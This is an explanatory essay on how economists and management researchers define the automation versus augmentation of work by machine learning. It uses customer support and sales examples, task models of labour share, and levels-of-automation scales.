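# Augmenting versus automating human work with machine learning: definitions, measures and evidence from sales and service

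## What does it mean to automate or to augment a task?

A machine automates a task when it performs the task in a person's place, with little or no further human involvement. It augments a worker when the worker still performs the task, or still decides its outcome, with the machine's help. The automatic telephone switch, which Almon Strowger invented in the nineteenth century, automated the connecting of calls, which operators had done by hand. As Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb recount in *The Turing Transformation* (2023), the job of operator, which had once employed more than 200,000 Americans, almost disappeared. A spreadsheet augments an accountant, who still prepares the accounts but leaves the arithmetic to the software.

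Most present-day uses of machine learning are harder to classify as automation or augmentation, and the classification matters. Raisch and Krakowski (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Management*, reviewed three widely read business books that all advised managers to favour augmentation, and noted that large companies had publicly endorsed it too. IBM, for instance, states in its corporate principles that the purpose of its AI is to augment human intelligence. Because firms use the word "augmentation" to reassure their staff, it needs a definition that outsiders can check.

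### Tasks, jobs and software that learns

*The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets* (Autor, 2013) defines a task as a unit of work activity that produces output. A skill is a capability that a worker brings to tasks. For example, answering a customer's billing question is a task, and patience is a skill the worker can bring to it. A job is a bundle of tasks, and a new technology usually suits some of them better than others.

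Machine learning (ML) is software that infers patterns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Generative AI is machine learning that produces text, images or speech.

In an invented example, a company sells accounting software by subscription, and a customer writes in, annoyed that the company has charged her twice for March. A human support agent has six tasks to do before the case closes. Machine learning could either automate each task or augment the agent doing it.

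| Task | Automated | Augmented |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting requests | Software reads the message and sends it to the billing queue | Software proposes a queue and a priority; the agent confirms or changes them |
| Finding the relevant policy | Software picks the rule on double charges and applies it | Software lists the likeliest pages of the manual; the agent reads them and chooses |
| Drafting a reply | Software writes the reply and sends it | Software shows a draft; the agent edits it, sends it or throws it away |
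| Deciding on a refund | Software grants or refuses the refund | Software shows the payment history and a recommendation; the agent decides |
| Calming an angry customer | A chatbot or synthetic voice conducts the whole exchange | Software flags rising anger and suggests wording; the agent does the talking |
| Logging the case | Software writes the summary and files it | Software fills in the form; the agent corrects it before filing |

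Which column applies does not depend on how well the software works. A program that wrongly refuses the refund has still automated the decision. A firm also does not have to choose one column for a whole task. It might let the software pay refunds under $50 and pass larger claims to a person. This is partial automation, in which the machine does part of the task and a person does the rest.

Writers who describe a job as automated or augmented have to specify how much of the work the term covers, who decides the outcome, and whether the term refers to the tool, how people use it, or the effects on employment and pay. Much of the disagreement in the literature arises because writers answer these questions differently.

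### How large a piece of work

Suppose the company automates only the sorting of messages. This is automation at the level of the task, because a machine now does the sorting that a person used to do. But it looks more like augmentation at the level of the job, because the agent arrives to a sorted queue and spends the morning on customers.

Published definitions differ in whether they start from the task or the worker. For Raisch and Krakowski, people automate a task when they hand it over to a machine and augment it when they carry it out in close interaction with one. Steven Miller, who wrote a book of 29 case studies of people working with AI with Thomas Davenport, starts from the worker. Eastwood reports in *New book explores how AI really changes the way we work* that Miller uses "automation" only when a machine completes enough tasks to displace the person who did them. He calls automating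 smaller tasks, short of an entire job, augmentation. The automatic queue is therefore automation by Raisch and Krakowski's definition and augmentation by Miller's.

The choice of definition affects the conclusions. Davenport told the same audience that augmentation did not appear to eliminate jobs. Miller's definition makes this partly true automatically, because it counts any case in which the machine displaces the worker as automation.

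The same technology can automate some tasks and augment others. Autor gives the example of airport check-in, where machines that print boarding passes and assign seats took over work from gate agents, while computers also let those agents find alternative flights and issue new tickets quickly. An assessment of how computing changed the gate agent's job has to include both effects.

A task can also be divided into smaller ones. In the "augmented" column above, the software that lists pages of the manual has automated the searching and left the reading to the agent. If one divides tasks finely enough, nearly every case of augmentation contains an automated step, and the distinction between augmenting and automating stops being useful. The distinction works best for tasks whose output someone could inspect separately, such as the answer to one question or the decision on one refund.

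### Who decides the outcome

Two companies might both say that a human approves every refund. At the first, the software displays the payment history and recommends a refund, and the agent is free to disagree. At the second, the software has already reached a result, the agent clicks "approve" forty times an hour, and a supervisor wants a written reason for every refusal. Only the first agent decides whether to give the refund. The second agent's click is closer to the "little" in "little or no further involvement", so that arrangement is nearer to automation than the company's description suggests.

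The best-known study of a support tool, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), followed agents at a large business-software firm as they gained access to a program that reads the chat with a customer and suggests replies. Only the agent sees the suggestions, and the agent may send, edit or ignore them. This makes a mistaken or irrelevant suggestion less likely to reach a customer. When the program has too little training data for a situation, it makes no suggestion.

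The law can also require a person to make the decision. Eastwood reports Davenport's example of Ping An Good Doctor, a diagnostic service in Asia. The system saves the doctor time, but a diagnosis is not valid unless a physician produces it.

Workers who have formal authority over a decision may not exercise it. Jarrahi's *In the Age of the Smart Artificial Intelligence* warns of "cognitive complacency", in which workers passively carry out a system's directions, and cites research showing that people may give automated advice more weight than advice from other sources. Researchers can observe part of this by measuring adherence, which is how often or how closely a worker follows the machine's suggestions. High adherence alone is ambiguous, because if an agent sends 95% of drafts unchanged, the agent may have stopped reading them or the drafts may be good.

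### The tool, its use or its effect

Calling a tool "augmenting" or "automating" can describe what its builders intended, which may differ from how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accurately describe the support tool as designed to augment agents "rather than replace" them, but an agent who sends every draft unread has in effect automated the drafting, without any change to the software.

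A tool that augments agents' work can still reduce the number of jobs. Suppose a drafting tool helps each agent close five cases an hour instead of four. A company that receives 2,000 cases an hour would then need 400 agents instead of 500, and might cut the other hundred positions unless quicker service brings in more customers or the company finds those agents other work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have no data on wages, the firm's overall demand for labour or the skills of the people it hired. They note that in the longer run firms might hire more novices, because the tool makes novices productive, or look for a stronger system that needs no agents at all.

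Automating a task can also open an occupation to more workers. London taxi drivers typically studied for three to four years to pass a test on the city's streets, and digital maps then gave the same ability to anyone with a phone. An engineer would call this the automation of navigation, and Agrawal and colleagues report that taxi drivers' wages fell. But the maps also let people who drove but could not navigate enter the trade. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018; by 2023 more than ten times as many people drove for Uber alone. (The headcounts exaggerate the growth in work, since many Uber drivers put in only a few hours a week.) Because the same technology can hurt some workers and help others, Agrawal and colleagues argue that an engineer's label for a task has little to do with the economic effect on workers. They add that a tool built to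 augment people with rare and valuable skills can widen inequality.

The same could happen in a support centre. If software copies what the best agents do and passes it on to beginners, it augments the beginners and makes the best agents' skill less scarce.

Economists who build formal models of tasks often use "augment" in an even narrower sense. *Tasks at Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2024) defines technology as augmenting labour when it makes workers more productive at tasks they already perform. This definition concerns output per worker and doesn't specify who makes the final decision on, for example, a refund.

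### Why machine learning reopened the question

Before ML spread, whether a machine could take over a task depended largely on the nature of the task, because conventional software needs explicit instructions. A programmer can code a rule such as "refund any duplicate charge reported within thirty days", but nobody can write a comparable rule for soothing an angry customer. Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued in 2003, in a passage that Autor quotes, that computers substitute for workers in tasks that follow explicit rules and complement them in problem-solving and complex communication. On that view, the computer would log the case and apply a simple refund rule, while the agent would handle the difficult conversation, where the computer might help by displaying information better.

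The obstacle was what economists call Polanyi's paradox, after the philosopher Michael Polanyi's observation that we "know more than we can tell". Good agents know when to ask another question before settling on a diagnosis, but often can't say how they know. ML avoids this obstacle because nobody has to put that knowledge into words. As Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) explain in *What Can Machines Learn and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, the software infers how inputs relate to outputs.

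The support tool in *Generative AI at Work* is an example of this procedure. Its makers started from a version of GPT, OpenAI's family of language models, and trained it further on a large set of conversations between agents and customers. Each conversation had labels for its results, such as whether the agent solved the problem and how long that took, and for whether the firm regarded the agent as a top performer. Further training favoured replies that expressed empathy and pointed to the right technical document. Without anyone having to define tact, the model learned wordings that tended to precede a good result, including cheerful assurances that the agent could certainly help.

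So machines could now take on tasks that depend on tacit skill, which people learn by doing and cannot fully explain. A model that can suggest a reply to an agent can, technically, also send it straight to the customer, so whether to assist or replace the agent is the firm's decision, based on cost, error and trust. That decision need not be permanent. Raisch and Krakowski argue that augmentation can prepare the way for automation, as part of what they call the automation–augmentation paradox.

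In 2018, Brynjolfsson and colleagues had people rate how suitable 2,069 work activities were for machine learning. Most occupations included some suitable tasks, but few if any consisted entirely of them, so the researchers expected firms to redesign jobs more often than eliminate them. The ratings reflect what machine learning could do before language models could hold a conversation, and they do not account for cost, law or custom. The finding that suitability varies within a job has probably held up better than the ratings of particular tasks.

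### Automating and informating

The social scientist Shoshana Zuboff drew an earlier, overlapping distinction between automating and "informating" in *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), which reported several years of research in offices and factories that had recently moved to computers. A computer system automates when, like earlier machinery, it replaces human effort with a more continuous and controlled process. It informates when it also produces information about the work, which, according to Zuboff's website, makes activities "visible, knowable, and shareable in a new way". Burton-Jones, in *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?*, attributes informating to the system's ability to record data about the work people do through it, which the organisation can learn from.

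In the support job, software that files the case also records what the customer asked, what the agent answered and how long it took. An agent with access to these records might notice that double charges often involve one payment provider. Jarrahi, who applies Zuboff's terms to AI, treats informating as a route to augmentation because it can give workers a wider view of their work and new skills in interpreting it.

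Informating a job differs from augmenting it, however, because the record may go to the agent or only to a manager who uses it to watch the agent. With ML, recorded conversations also become training data, a use that is easy to overlook in the older vocabulary. The support tool was trained on agents' past work, so a system that informates can supply the material for automating the job later.

### Why sales and service make a useful test

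These records are one reason why researchers have studied the effects of machine help in sales and service. Firms routinely keep the text of support chats and measure results. The company that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied tracked average handling time, the share of problems that the agent solved, and a satisfaction score (the percentage of surveyed customers who would recommend the agent, minus the percentage who would not). Its agents did much the same job at every location, and customers went to whichever agent was free, so the agents' results are fairly comparable. The outcome is often even clearer in sales, where firms can see whether the customer bought.

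The work also involves a good deal of personal contact. Support agents deal with frustrated people, and the average chat at that company lasted 40 minutes, much of it spent working out what was wrong. The job therefore combines tasks that a programmer could have reduced to rules decades ago with tasks that depend on judgement and tone, so a researcher can study how a tool affects both.

In their 2018 paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues list good measurement among the criteria for a task that suits ML, because a machine needs a clear record of actions and results to learn from. The measurement that makes sales and service easy to study also makes them easy to teach to a machine. Results from these fields may therefore overstate what the same tools would do in work such as teaching or management, where success is harder to count and slower to appear.

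## How do economists draw the line?

Economists use "augment" in a narrower sense in models of how technology changes the demand for labour. In Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's model, automation moves a task from people to machines, while augmentation leaves it with people and raises their output. The two have different effects on labour's share of income, the fraction of the value of output that workers receive as pay.

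### The task model

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as the completion of a range of tasks. Making a shirt, for example, takes design, spinning, weaving, accounting and sales. They place all the tasks on a line from *N* − 1 to *N*, ordered so that people's advantage over machines grows towards *N*. Machines do the tasks up to a threshold, *I*, and people do the tasks above it. They assume that using a machine is cheaper wherever one can do the task.

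Suppose that *N* is 1, so that the tasks run from 0 to 1, and that *I* is 0.4. Machines then do 40% of the tasks and people do 60%. To get from tasks to incomes, the model also needs a rule for how spending divides among tasks. In the simplest version, which economists call Cobb–Douglas, every task takes a fixed slice of total spending, however cheap or expensive it becomes. The money spent on machine tasks goes to the owners of machines and the rest goes to workers, which gives

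$$\text{labour's share of income} = N - I$$

or 60% in this case.

Automation raises *I*. If machines become able to do the tasks between 0.4 and 0.5, labour's share falls to 50%. New tasks raise *N*. If firms start to need people for tasks between 1 and 1.1, the line runs from 0.1 to 1.1, and labour's share returns to 1.1 − 0.5, or 60%. The line always has a length of one, so each new task at the top replaces an old one at the bottom, though Acemoglu and Restrepo note that nothing major changes if the old tasks stay. Labour-augmenting technology changes neither *N* nor *I*. If every worker becomes 15% more productive at the tasks above the threshold, output rises and labour's share stays the same.

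Automation tends to raise output but lower labour's share of it, so the total that employers pay for labour, the wage bill, can rise or fall. The wage bill equals the value of output multiplied by labour's share. The displacement effect is the loss of labour demand as machines take over tasks. The productivity effect is the gain in labour demand from cheaper production, because a growing business needs more of the tasks that people still do. In the example, output of 100 and a labour share of 60% give a wage bill of 60. Once automation has cut the share to 50%, output has to reach 120 for workers as a group to earn as much as before. New tasks also have a productivity effect, but they increase labour's share too, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect, so they always raise the demand for labour.

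The size of the productivity effect depends on how much money the machine saves. In the Cobb–Douglas version, automating a further 1% of tasks raises output by 1% multiplied by the natural logarithm of the worker's cost divided by the machine's cost, if the amounts of labour and machinery in the economy stay fixed. It also lowers labour's share by one percentage point, a loss of about 1.67% if the share starts at 60%. The wage bill therefore rises only if the logarithm exceeds 1.67, which requires the machine to cost less than about a fifth of what the worker costs for the same task. A machine that costs half as much as the worker saves the firm money but lowers the wage bill.

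Acemoglu and Restrepo call automation that saves little "so-so" technology, and they consider it a greater threat to employment and wages than brilliant technology. One of their examples is automated customer service, which had replaced human representatives even though people generally thought it was poor. They were writing in 2019 about phone menus and early chatbots. Software that resolves problems well would raise productivity more, but agents would still lose the tasks it took over.

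Outside the Cobb–Douglas case, spending can shift between tasks as their costs change. The general formula is

$$s_L = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1-\Gamma}{\Gamma}\left(\frac{R/A_K}{W/A_L}\right)^{1-\sigma}}$$

where *s*<sub>L</sub> is labour's share, Γ is the share of tasks that people do (adjusted for how productive people and machines are at them), *W* is the wage, *R* is the cost of renting a machine, and *A*<sub>L</sub> and *A*<sub>K</sub> are the productivity of labour and machines. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can stand in for another. When σ is 1, the bracket drops out and the share is simply Γ, which then equals *N* − *I*.

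Acemoglu and Restrepo use an estimate of 0.8 for σ in US industries. With that value, and with wages and machine costs unchanged, a 15% rise in labour's productivity lowers labour's share from 60% to about 59.3%. So labour-augmenting technology leaves the share exactly unchanged only in the simplest version, but in the general version it changes the share only slightly. Such technology also raises the total demand for labour as long as σ is greater than 1 minus labour's share, and 0.8 is well above the 0.4 required here.

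The model suggests that in the US, new tasks once kept pace with automation but later fell behind. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that between 1947 and 1987, displacement reduced labour demand by 0.48% a year and reinstatement increased it by 0.47%. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement rose to 0.7% a year and reinstatement fell to 0.35%. Together with slower productivity growth, this reduced growth in the wage bill per head of population from 2.5% a year to 1.33%.

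Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred these estimates from changes in each industry's labour share, rather than by observing machines taking over tasks. They treated any fall that wages and machine costs could not explain as displacement, and any unexplained rise as reinstatement. The method assumes competitive markets, so an industry whose firms had only gained the power to charge more would appear to have automated.

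### Why augmentation can also cost jobs

If each agent at a support centre resolves 2.5 issues an hour, the centre needs 400 agents to resolve 1,000 issues an hour. Suppose the company gives them a tool that raises output per agent by 15%, about the average gain that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured for a support tool. Each agent now resolves 2.875 issues an hour. If customers still bring 1,000 issues an hour, about 348 agents can handle them, and the company can do without the other 52. To keep all 400 busy, it would need 1,150 issues an hour, 15% more than before.

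Now suppose the company instead hands 40% of the issues to a machine that resolves them without an agent. That leaves 600 issues an hour, which 240 agents can handle. To employ 400 agents again, the centre would need about 1,667 issues an hour, an increase of 67%. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) models how the share of work to hand over depends on costs.

In this example, automation eliminates three times as many jobs as augmentation only because the change is larger. An augmenting tool that raised each agent's output by 67% would also cut the number of agents needed to 240, and one that doubled output would cut it to 200. Augmentation can therefore displace workers in the everyday sense, even though its displacement effect in the model is zero.

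This seems to conflict with the result that labour-augmenting technology raises the demand for labour. The two cases differ in how customers respond when a service becomes cheaper. In the Cobb–Douglas version, customers spend a fixed amount on each task, so they buy proportionally more of a task when it becomes cheaper. In the example of the centre with 1,000 issues an hour, they buy no more.

Economists measure this response by the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage rise in the quantity people buy when the price falls by 1%. If agents' wages are the centre's only cost and it passes the whole saving from the 15% tool on to its customers, employment depends on the elasticity as follows.

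| Elasticity of demand | Issues per hour | Agents needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 348 |
| 0.5 | 1,072 | 373 |
| 1 | 1,150 | 400 |
| 2 | 1,323 | 460 |

Real conditions are less favourable to the agents. If wages are only 60% of the centre's costs, the tool lowers the price by about 8% instead of 13%, and the elasticity has to be about 1.7 to save all 400 jobs. In the automated case, a machine that resolves an issue at a quarter of an agent's cost lowers the price by 30% where wages are the only other cost, and the elasticity has to be about 1.4. Customers also rarely pay for support by the issue, so they mostly save waiting time rather than money. The number of issues depends largely on how many copies of the software the company sells and how often it fails. Demand for support is probably not very elastic, at least in the short run.

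*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which firms can fill positions with AI workers as well as people. Unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points when the elasticity of demand was 1.5 but by 0.7 points when it was 4, although AI ended up doing about a third of the work in both cases. Firms put AI into new positions if they could expand and into existing ones if they could not. The sizes of these effects come from the simulation's assumptions and are not forecasts. In the low-elasticity case, reduced hiring accounted for 13 of the 21.6 jobs lost and layoffs for 8.6. This is useful to know when reading company announcements, because a firm can cut many jobs while laying off few people.

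Workers may also find jobs in other industries. Acemoglu and Restrepo write that as machines spread across American farms between about 1850 and 1870, labour's share of agricultural income fell from 33% to 17%. Demand for labour across the economy still rose, because activity moved into industry, which used more labour and was creating new kinds of factory work. A support centre's headcount cannot show whether the agents who leave are finding jobs in other industries.

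### Five kinds of technology

The terms "automation" and "augmentation" do not cover everything technology does to workers. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, a February policy paper by Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), divides technologies into five categories and illustrates four of them with electricians' work.

| Category | Example | Predicted effect on pay |
|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Up or down, depending on how far the price of the work falls |
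| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster model replaces the first electric stripper | Up or down, for the same reason |
| Automation | A robot installs the cable | Often down, because the installer's expertise loses its value |
| Expertise-levelling | A pulse oximeter lets a medical technician read a patient's blood oxygen, which used to require a blood sample and several specialists | Up for the newcomers; often down for those who did the work before |
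| New-task-creating | Ethernet and fibre optics require cabling that nobody previously had to plan or install | Up |

Whether cable strippers benefit installers again depends on the elasticity of demand. If the price of installation falls faster than the amount of installation rises, the installers earn less. Improving a machine that already does a task takes no further work away from people, so it is less threatening than it may sound. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *Modeling Automation*, call this the "deepening" of automation. A support centre does this when it buys better software to sort a queue that software already sorts.

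Acemoglu and colleagues call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They define expertise as the specific know-how a task requires, which earns a good wage only when it is both useful and scarce. For example, air traffic controllers and school crossing guards both direct traffic, but controllers typically earn about three and a half times as much because almost any able-bodied adult can learn to be a crossing guard in a few days. They consider only the fifth category pro-worker without qualification.

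To show how much design matters, they imagine three AI tools for aircraft mechanics. The first guides an untrained person through every repair. It automates the mechanic's expertise by making training unnecessary, even though a person still does the repair. The second helps trained mechanics diagnose unusual faults, which extends their expertise but also lets novices do work that used to go to veterans. Only the third clearly passes the test, because it teaches mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a field with almost no existing workers to undercut.

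Joshua Gans, an economist who co-wrote *The Turing Transformation*, read the paper and doubted that anyone knows what pro-worker AI is. He argues that a tool that expands workers' capabilities normally gives those capabilities to more people, which makes them less scarce and so less valuable. The definition, however, requires a tool to expand capabilities without making them less valuable. Gans also points out that teaching levels expertise. Universal schooling ended the high earnings of the few who could read and write, yet nobody calls it anti-worker. He would prefer to start from market failure, meaning some reason to think that firms choose the wrong technology because prices do not reflect all its costs, as with pollution.

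The scarcity objection shows that the definition needs a condition, but that condition can be met. An ability can spread and still rise in price if demand for it grows faster than supply. Data science hardly existed as an occupation before 2008, when the job title first appeared, but big data created demand for it, and by 2024 the United States had 246,000 data scientists with median earnings of $113,000. The objection is stronger against tools that spread an ability for which demand is not growing.

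Gans's comparison with schooling is harder to answer. Acemoglu and colleagues can reply that they call levelling technologies ambiguous rather than bad, and that they say a technology can fall outside their definition and still be socially desirable. But they also want governments to steer investment towards pro-worker AI, and a standard that universal literacy would fail is a poor guide for that. They do name a market failure of the kind Gans asks for. Managers may automate tasks in which workers earn more than they could elsewhere, even when this makes the firm less productive, because it moves money from workers to shareholders. But this is an argument against a particular motive for automating, and it applies whether or not anyone can say which tools are pro-worker.

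Several of the paper's examples suggest that whether a tool is pro-worker depends more on how a firm uses it than on the tool itself. Acemoglu and colleagues see pro-worker potential in an AI assistant that guides cleaners through their work orders and checks the results. They say Amazon's Flex app, which hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers, is not pro-worker, but they guess that the two tools differ little as technology and attribute the difference to intention. They also tentatively call a search tool for patent examiners pro-worker, but add that if examiners only do their old tasks faster, it may save labour without making their expertise more valuable.

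New tasks do not guarantee good pay, either. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* summarises research by Autor and three co-authors, in which people doing new work earned a premium because few others had the expertise. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery. These jobs paid little because the skills were common or quick to learn. Acemoglu and colleagues classify them as closer to "more work" than to "new work". This keeps bad jobs out of the fifth category, but it does so by making scarce expertise part of the definition of a new task.

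The five categories are still useful for describing what a tool does to a particular group of workers. The drafting tool in a support centre augments the average agent, levels the difference between novices and veterans, and automates part of the writing. Each description leads to a different prediction about somebody's pay, and a single label for the tool would hide those differences.

### Whose task, and which one

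In *Automation versus augmentation*, a magazine article summarising *The Turing Transformation*, Goldfarb, Gans and Agrawal write that "One worker's automation is another's augmentation." Their model generalises the case of taxi drivers and digital maps. In the model, a job combines a task that needs a rare skill with other tasks that most people can do. Once a machine does the difficult task, many more people can hold the job.

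Medicine is their most ambitious example. Diagnosis is arguably the skill that most distinguishes doctors from other medical staff, so an AI that diagnosed well would automate the core of their job, and their pay might stagnate. The United States had 760,000 jobs for physicians and surgeons in 2021, but it also had three million for registered nurses and millions more for pharmacists, paramedics and others. If nurses and other staff could diagnose with the AI's help, it would augment their work. The economist Michael Webb found that the verbs most common in machine-learning patents, such as "recognize" and "predict", are also common in the tasks of relatively well-paid workers, which suggests that automating the tasks of better-paid workers could augment others in many occupations.

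Goldfarb and colleagues give personal computers and the internet as examples of augmentation that widened inequality. Both did things no person could do and mostly raised the earnings of educated people, who were already well paid.

The argument depends on other workers being able to enter the market. If everyone in the market already has the rare skill, wages in the model can fall when the AI is expensive to run or when having one person do several tasks saves a lot of money. Laws can also keep newcomers out. A nurse who isn't legally allowed to diagnose patients gains nothing from a machine that can diagnose them, and Acemoglu and colleagues note that the American Medical Association has for decades resisted letting nurse practitioners do more of what doctors do.

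A job can also get worse even when more workers benefit. In the model, total labour income rises because production becomes cheaper, but the newcomers' gain is the difference between the new job and what they would have done otherwise. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that taxi drivers and chauffeurs in the United States earned 67% of the average American's earnings in 2000 and 55% in 2018, after ride-hailing apps had spread. The newcomers evidently still preferred this work to their alternatives.

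Economists also ask which of a job's tasks the machine takes, a question closely related to whose task it takes. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Expertise*, ask whether the tasks left after automation require more or less expertise than the job did before. Autor's 2026 lecture slides, *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, contrast ride-hailing, where software removed the expertise from driving a taxi but left the labour, with accounting, where it removed supporting tasks but left the expertise.

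Lecture slides from MIT (2026) compare two occupations that each lose 25% of their tasks. Productivity rises in both. If the lost tasks were the expert ones, more people qualify for the remaining work, so employment rises while wages stay level or fall. If they were the inexpert ones, fewer people qualify, so wages rise while employment stays level or falls.

In the support centre, the 40% of issues that the company hands to a machine would probably be the easy ones, such as forgotten passwords. The remaining agents would spend all day on difficult problems, and the company would have to pay for people who can solve them. If these problems take longer and each agent resolves only two an hour, the company would need 300 agents rather than 240. If instead the machine diagnosed the faults and the agents only passed on the solution in a friendly voice, the company could hire almost anyone with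 good manners, at lower wages. The machine could take over the same percentage of the work in both cases. Autor therefore warns in his slides that exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that a technology could do or help with, is not enough on its own to predict what happens to the workers.

The historical evidence in *Expertise* fits the prediction. In American occupations where automation removed inexpert tasks, such as accounting clerk, wages rose and employment fell. Where it removed expert tasks, wages fell and employment rose. This helps explain why computers often raised wages in the same routine occupations where they reduced employment.

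However, a higher average wage in an occupation does not mean that everyone in it got a pay rise. Autor and Thompson (2026) explain in *Beyond Job Displacement* that when a job becomes more demanding, it also loses its less expert workers. Part of the increase can come from these low earners leaving, and the average does not reflect what happened to them afterwards.

### Simplification

In all these accounts, a task either stays with people or goes to a machine. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, add the possibility that the task stays with people and becomes easier. In their model, what a worker produces in a task that no machine can do is

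$$y = \ell \, \gamma \, f(h, r)$$

where ℓ is the share of working time the person gives to the task, γ is how productive people are at it in general, *h* stands for the worker's skills and *r* for the skills that the task requires. The function *f* measures how well the two match. Augmentation raises γ, which helps everyone in the same proportion. Automation adds the task to the set that machines can do. Simplification lowers *r*, and this helps most the people whose skills used to fall short.

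Much of what people call augmentation is simplification by this definition. A spelling checker, for example, does little for a good speller. The support tool also raised the output of beginners far more than that of the best agents, so describing its effect as a 15% gain for everyone would be misleading. Simplification overlaps with the expertise-levelling category and with Autor and Thompson's argument, but the mechanism is different. In Autor and Thompson's case, a job becomes easier because a machine has taken over its hardest task, whereas with simplification the person still does the hard task but needs less skill for it.

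Althoff and Reichardt estimated the model from the careers of Americans in the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1979. They then used language models to rate how far AI could augment, automate or simplify each task. In their middle scenario for AI progress, average wages rise by 28%, and the ratio of wages at the 90th percentile to wages at the 10th falls by 24%. Augmentation and automation produce most of the rise in average wages but hardly affect inequality. Nearly all of the fall in inequality comes from simplification, which lets less skilled people compete for jobs they could not do before. The occupations that gain the most workers are often those in which relative pay falls the most, a pattern that Autor and Thompson also found in historical data.

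In the model, simplification also lowers average skill over time, because people build skills by doing tasks slightly beyond their ability and easier tasks teach them less. This loss of skill offsets part of the gain in output. For example, a support agent who always has a good suggestion on the screen may never learn to work out the answer alone.

These results assume that everyone uses AI. Less skilled workers have been slower to adopt it, so Althoff and Reichardt reran the middle scenario with a higher cost of adoption for them. The wage ratio still fell, by 15%, but the rise in average wages shrank from 28% to 0.3%. The prediction that AI will narrow wage gaps therefore depends much less on universal adoption than the prediction that it will raise average wages.

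## How do information systems and management researchers draw the line?

Researchers in information systems and management study how people and machines share work, while economists study how technology affects the demand for labour. Suppose the company that sells accounting software uses a program to price quotes for new customers. In January the program suggests a price and the salesperson sets it, but in February the program sets the price and the salesperson can only object. The salesperson no longer makes the pricing decision, though the company's payroll may be the same in both months.

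### Levels of automation

Engineers described such arrangements decades before sales offices used machine learning. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) examined how operators control underwater vehicles from a distance and set out a ten-level scale, from a person who does everything to a computer that acts alone. Seven of the levels, applied to a price quote, are as follows:

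| Level | What the computer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | The salesperson works out the price and writes the quote |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Software shows three suitable packages with prices |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Software recommends one package at a 10% discount |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Software writes the quote and sends it when the salesperson clicks "approve" |
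| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Software sends the quote after ten minutes unless the salesperson stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | Software sends the quote and copies in the salesperson |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | Software sends the quote and the salesperson never hears of it |

The software augments the salesperson's work at levels 3 and 4, because the salesperson still decides, and automates it from level 7 upwards. Levels 5 and 6 lie near the boundary. If the salesperson does nothing, the software sends no quotes at level 5 and every quote at level 6.

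Engineers use "automation" for almost the whole scale. *Automation*, a textbook chapter on how people interact with computers, quotes a definition that covers any system that performs a human function "partially or fully". By that definition the menu of three packages is automation, though most managers would call it augmentation.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explains that designers had traditionally given each task either to the person or to the machine. Operators who only watch a machine can lose track of what it is doing and perform badly when they have to step in. Researchers hoped that intermediate levels of automation would keep operators involved.

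A single number is too crude for most real systems, however. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) applied the levels separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A quoting program might collect the customer's records, estimate what the customer would pay and send the finished quote, but leave the salesperson to set the price, which matters most to the customer. It would score low on choosing an action and high on the other three functions.

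Parasuraman and colleagues also observed that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". They therefore judged a design mainly by its effects on the operator: mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. An economist's model of tasks leaves out most of these effects unless they eventually change output or pay.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to the scale because it assumes that more automation must mean less human control. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) reports that he considers this assumption outdated and potentially dangerous, and that he prefers to rate automation and human control separately. A quoting program would rate high on both if it did all the calculations but still let the salesperson change any assumption, see the effect on the price and withdraw the quote.

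That is good advice for designers, who might otherwise remove controls for no reason. But the trade-off remains for a single decision, because if the salesperson's discount differs from the program's, one has to override the other.

### How augmentation can lead to automation

A level describes an arrangement at one moment, but companies change their arrangements. Raisch and Krakowski start from this point when they argue against the business books they reviewed: *The Second Machine Age* by Brynjolfsson and McAfee, *Only Humans Need Apply* by Davenport and Kirby, and *Human + Machine* by Daugherty and Wilson. According to these books, managers choose between automation and augmentation for a given task. They can automate the task if it is routine and well structured, and should augment the people who do it if it is complex.

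Raisch and Krakowski accept that a company faces a choice between automating and augmenting a given task at a given time, but they argue that this choice affects which options the company has later.

A company can automate expense claims immediately because they follow explicit rules. Judging job applicants takes tacit skill, so the company has to begin with augmentation. Experienced managers give a machine-learning system examples of past applicants and how they turned out. The system finds patterns, and the managers reject those that reflect chance or prejudice. With each round, the system captures more of what the managers know. If it becomes reliable enough, the company can let it judge applicants without the managers.

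Their first example is the bank JP Morgan Chase, where a team of experienced human resources managers worked with an AI system to find out which characteristics of applicants predicted good performance. The team spent a year removing predictors that were statistically biased or socially objectionable. The bank then automated the assessment of candidates, which it expected to make the process fairer, more consistent and faster.

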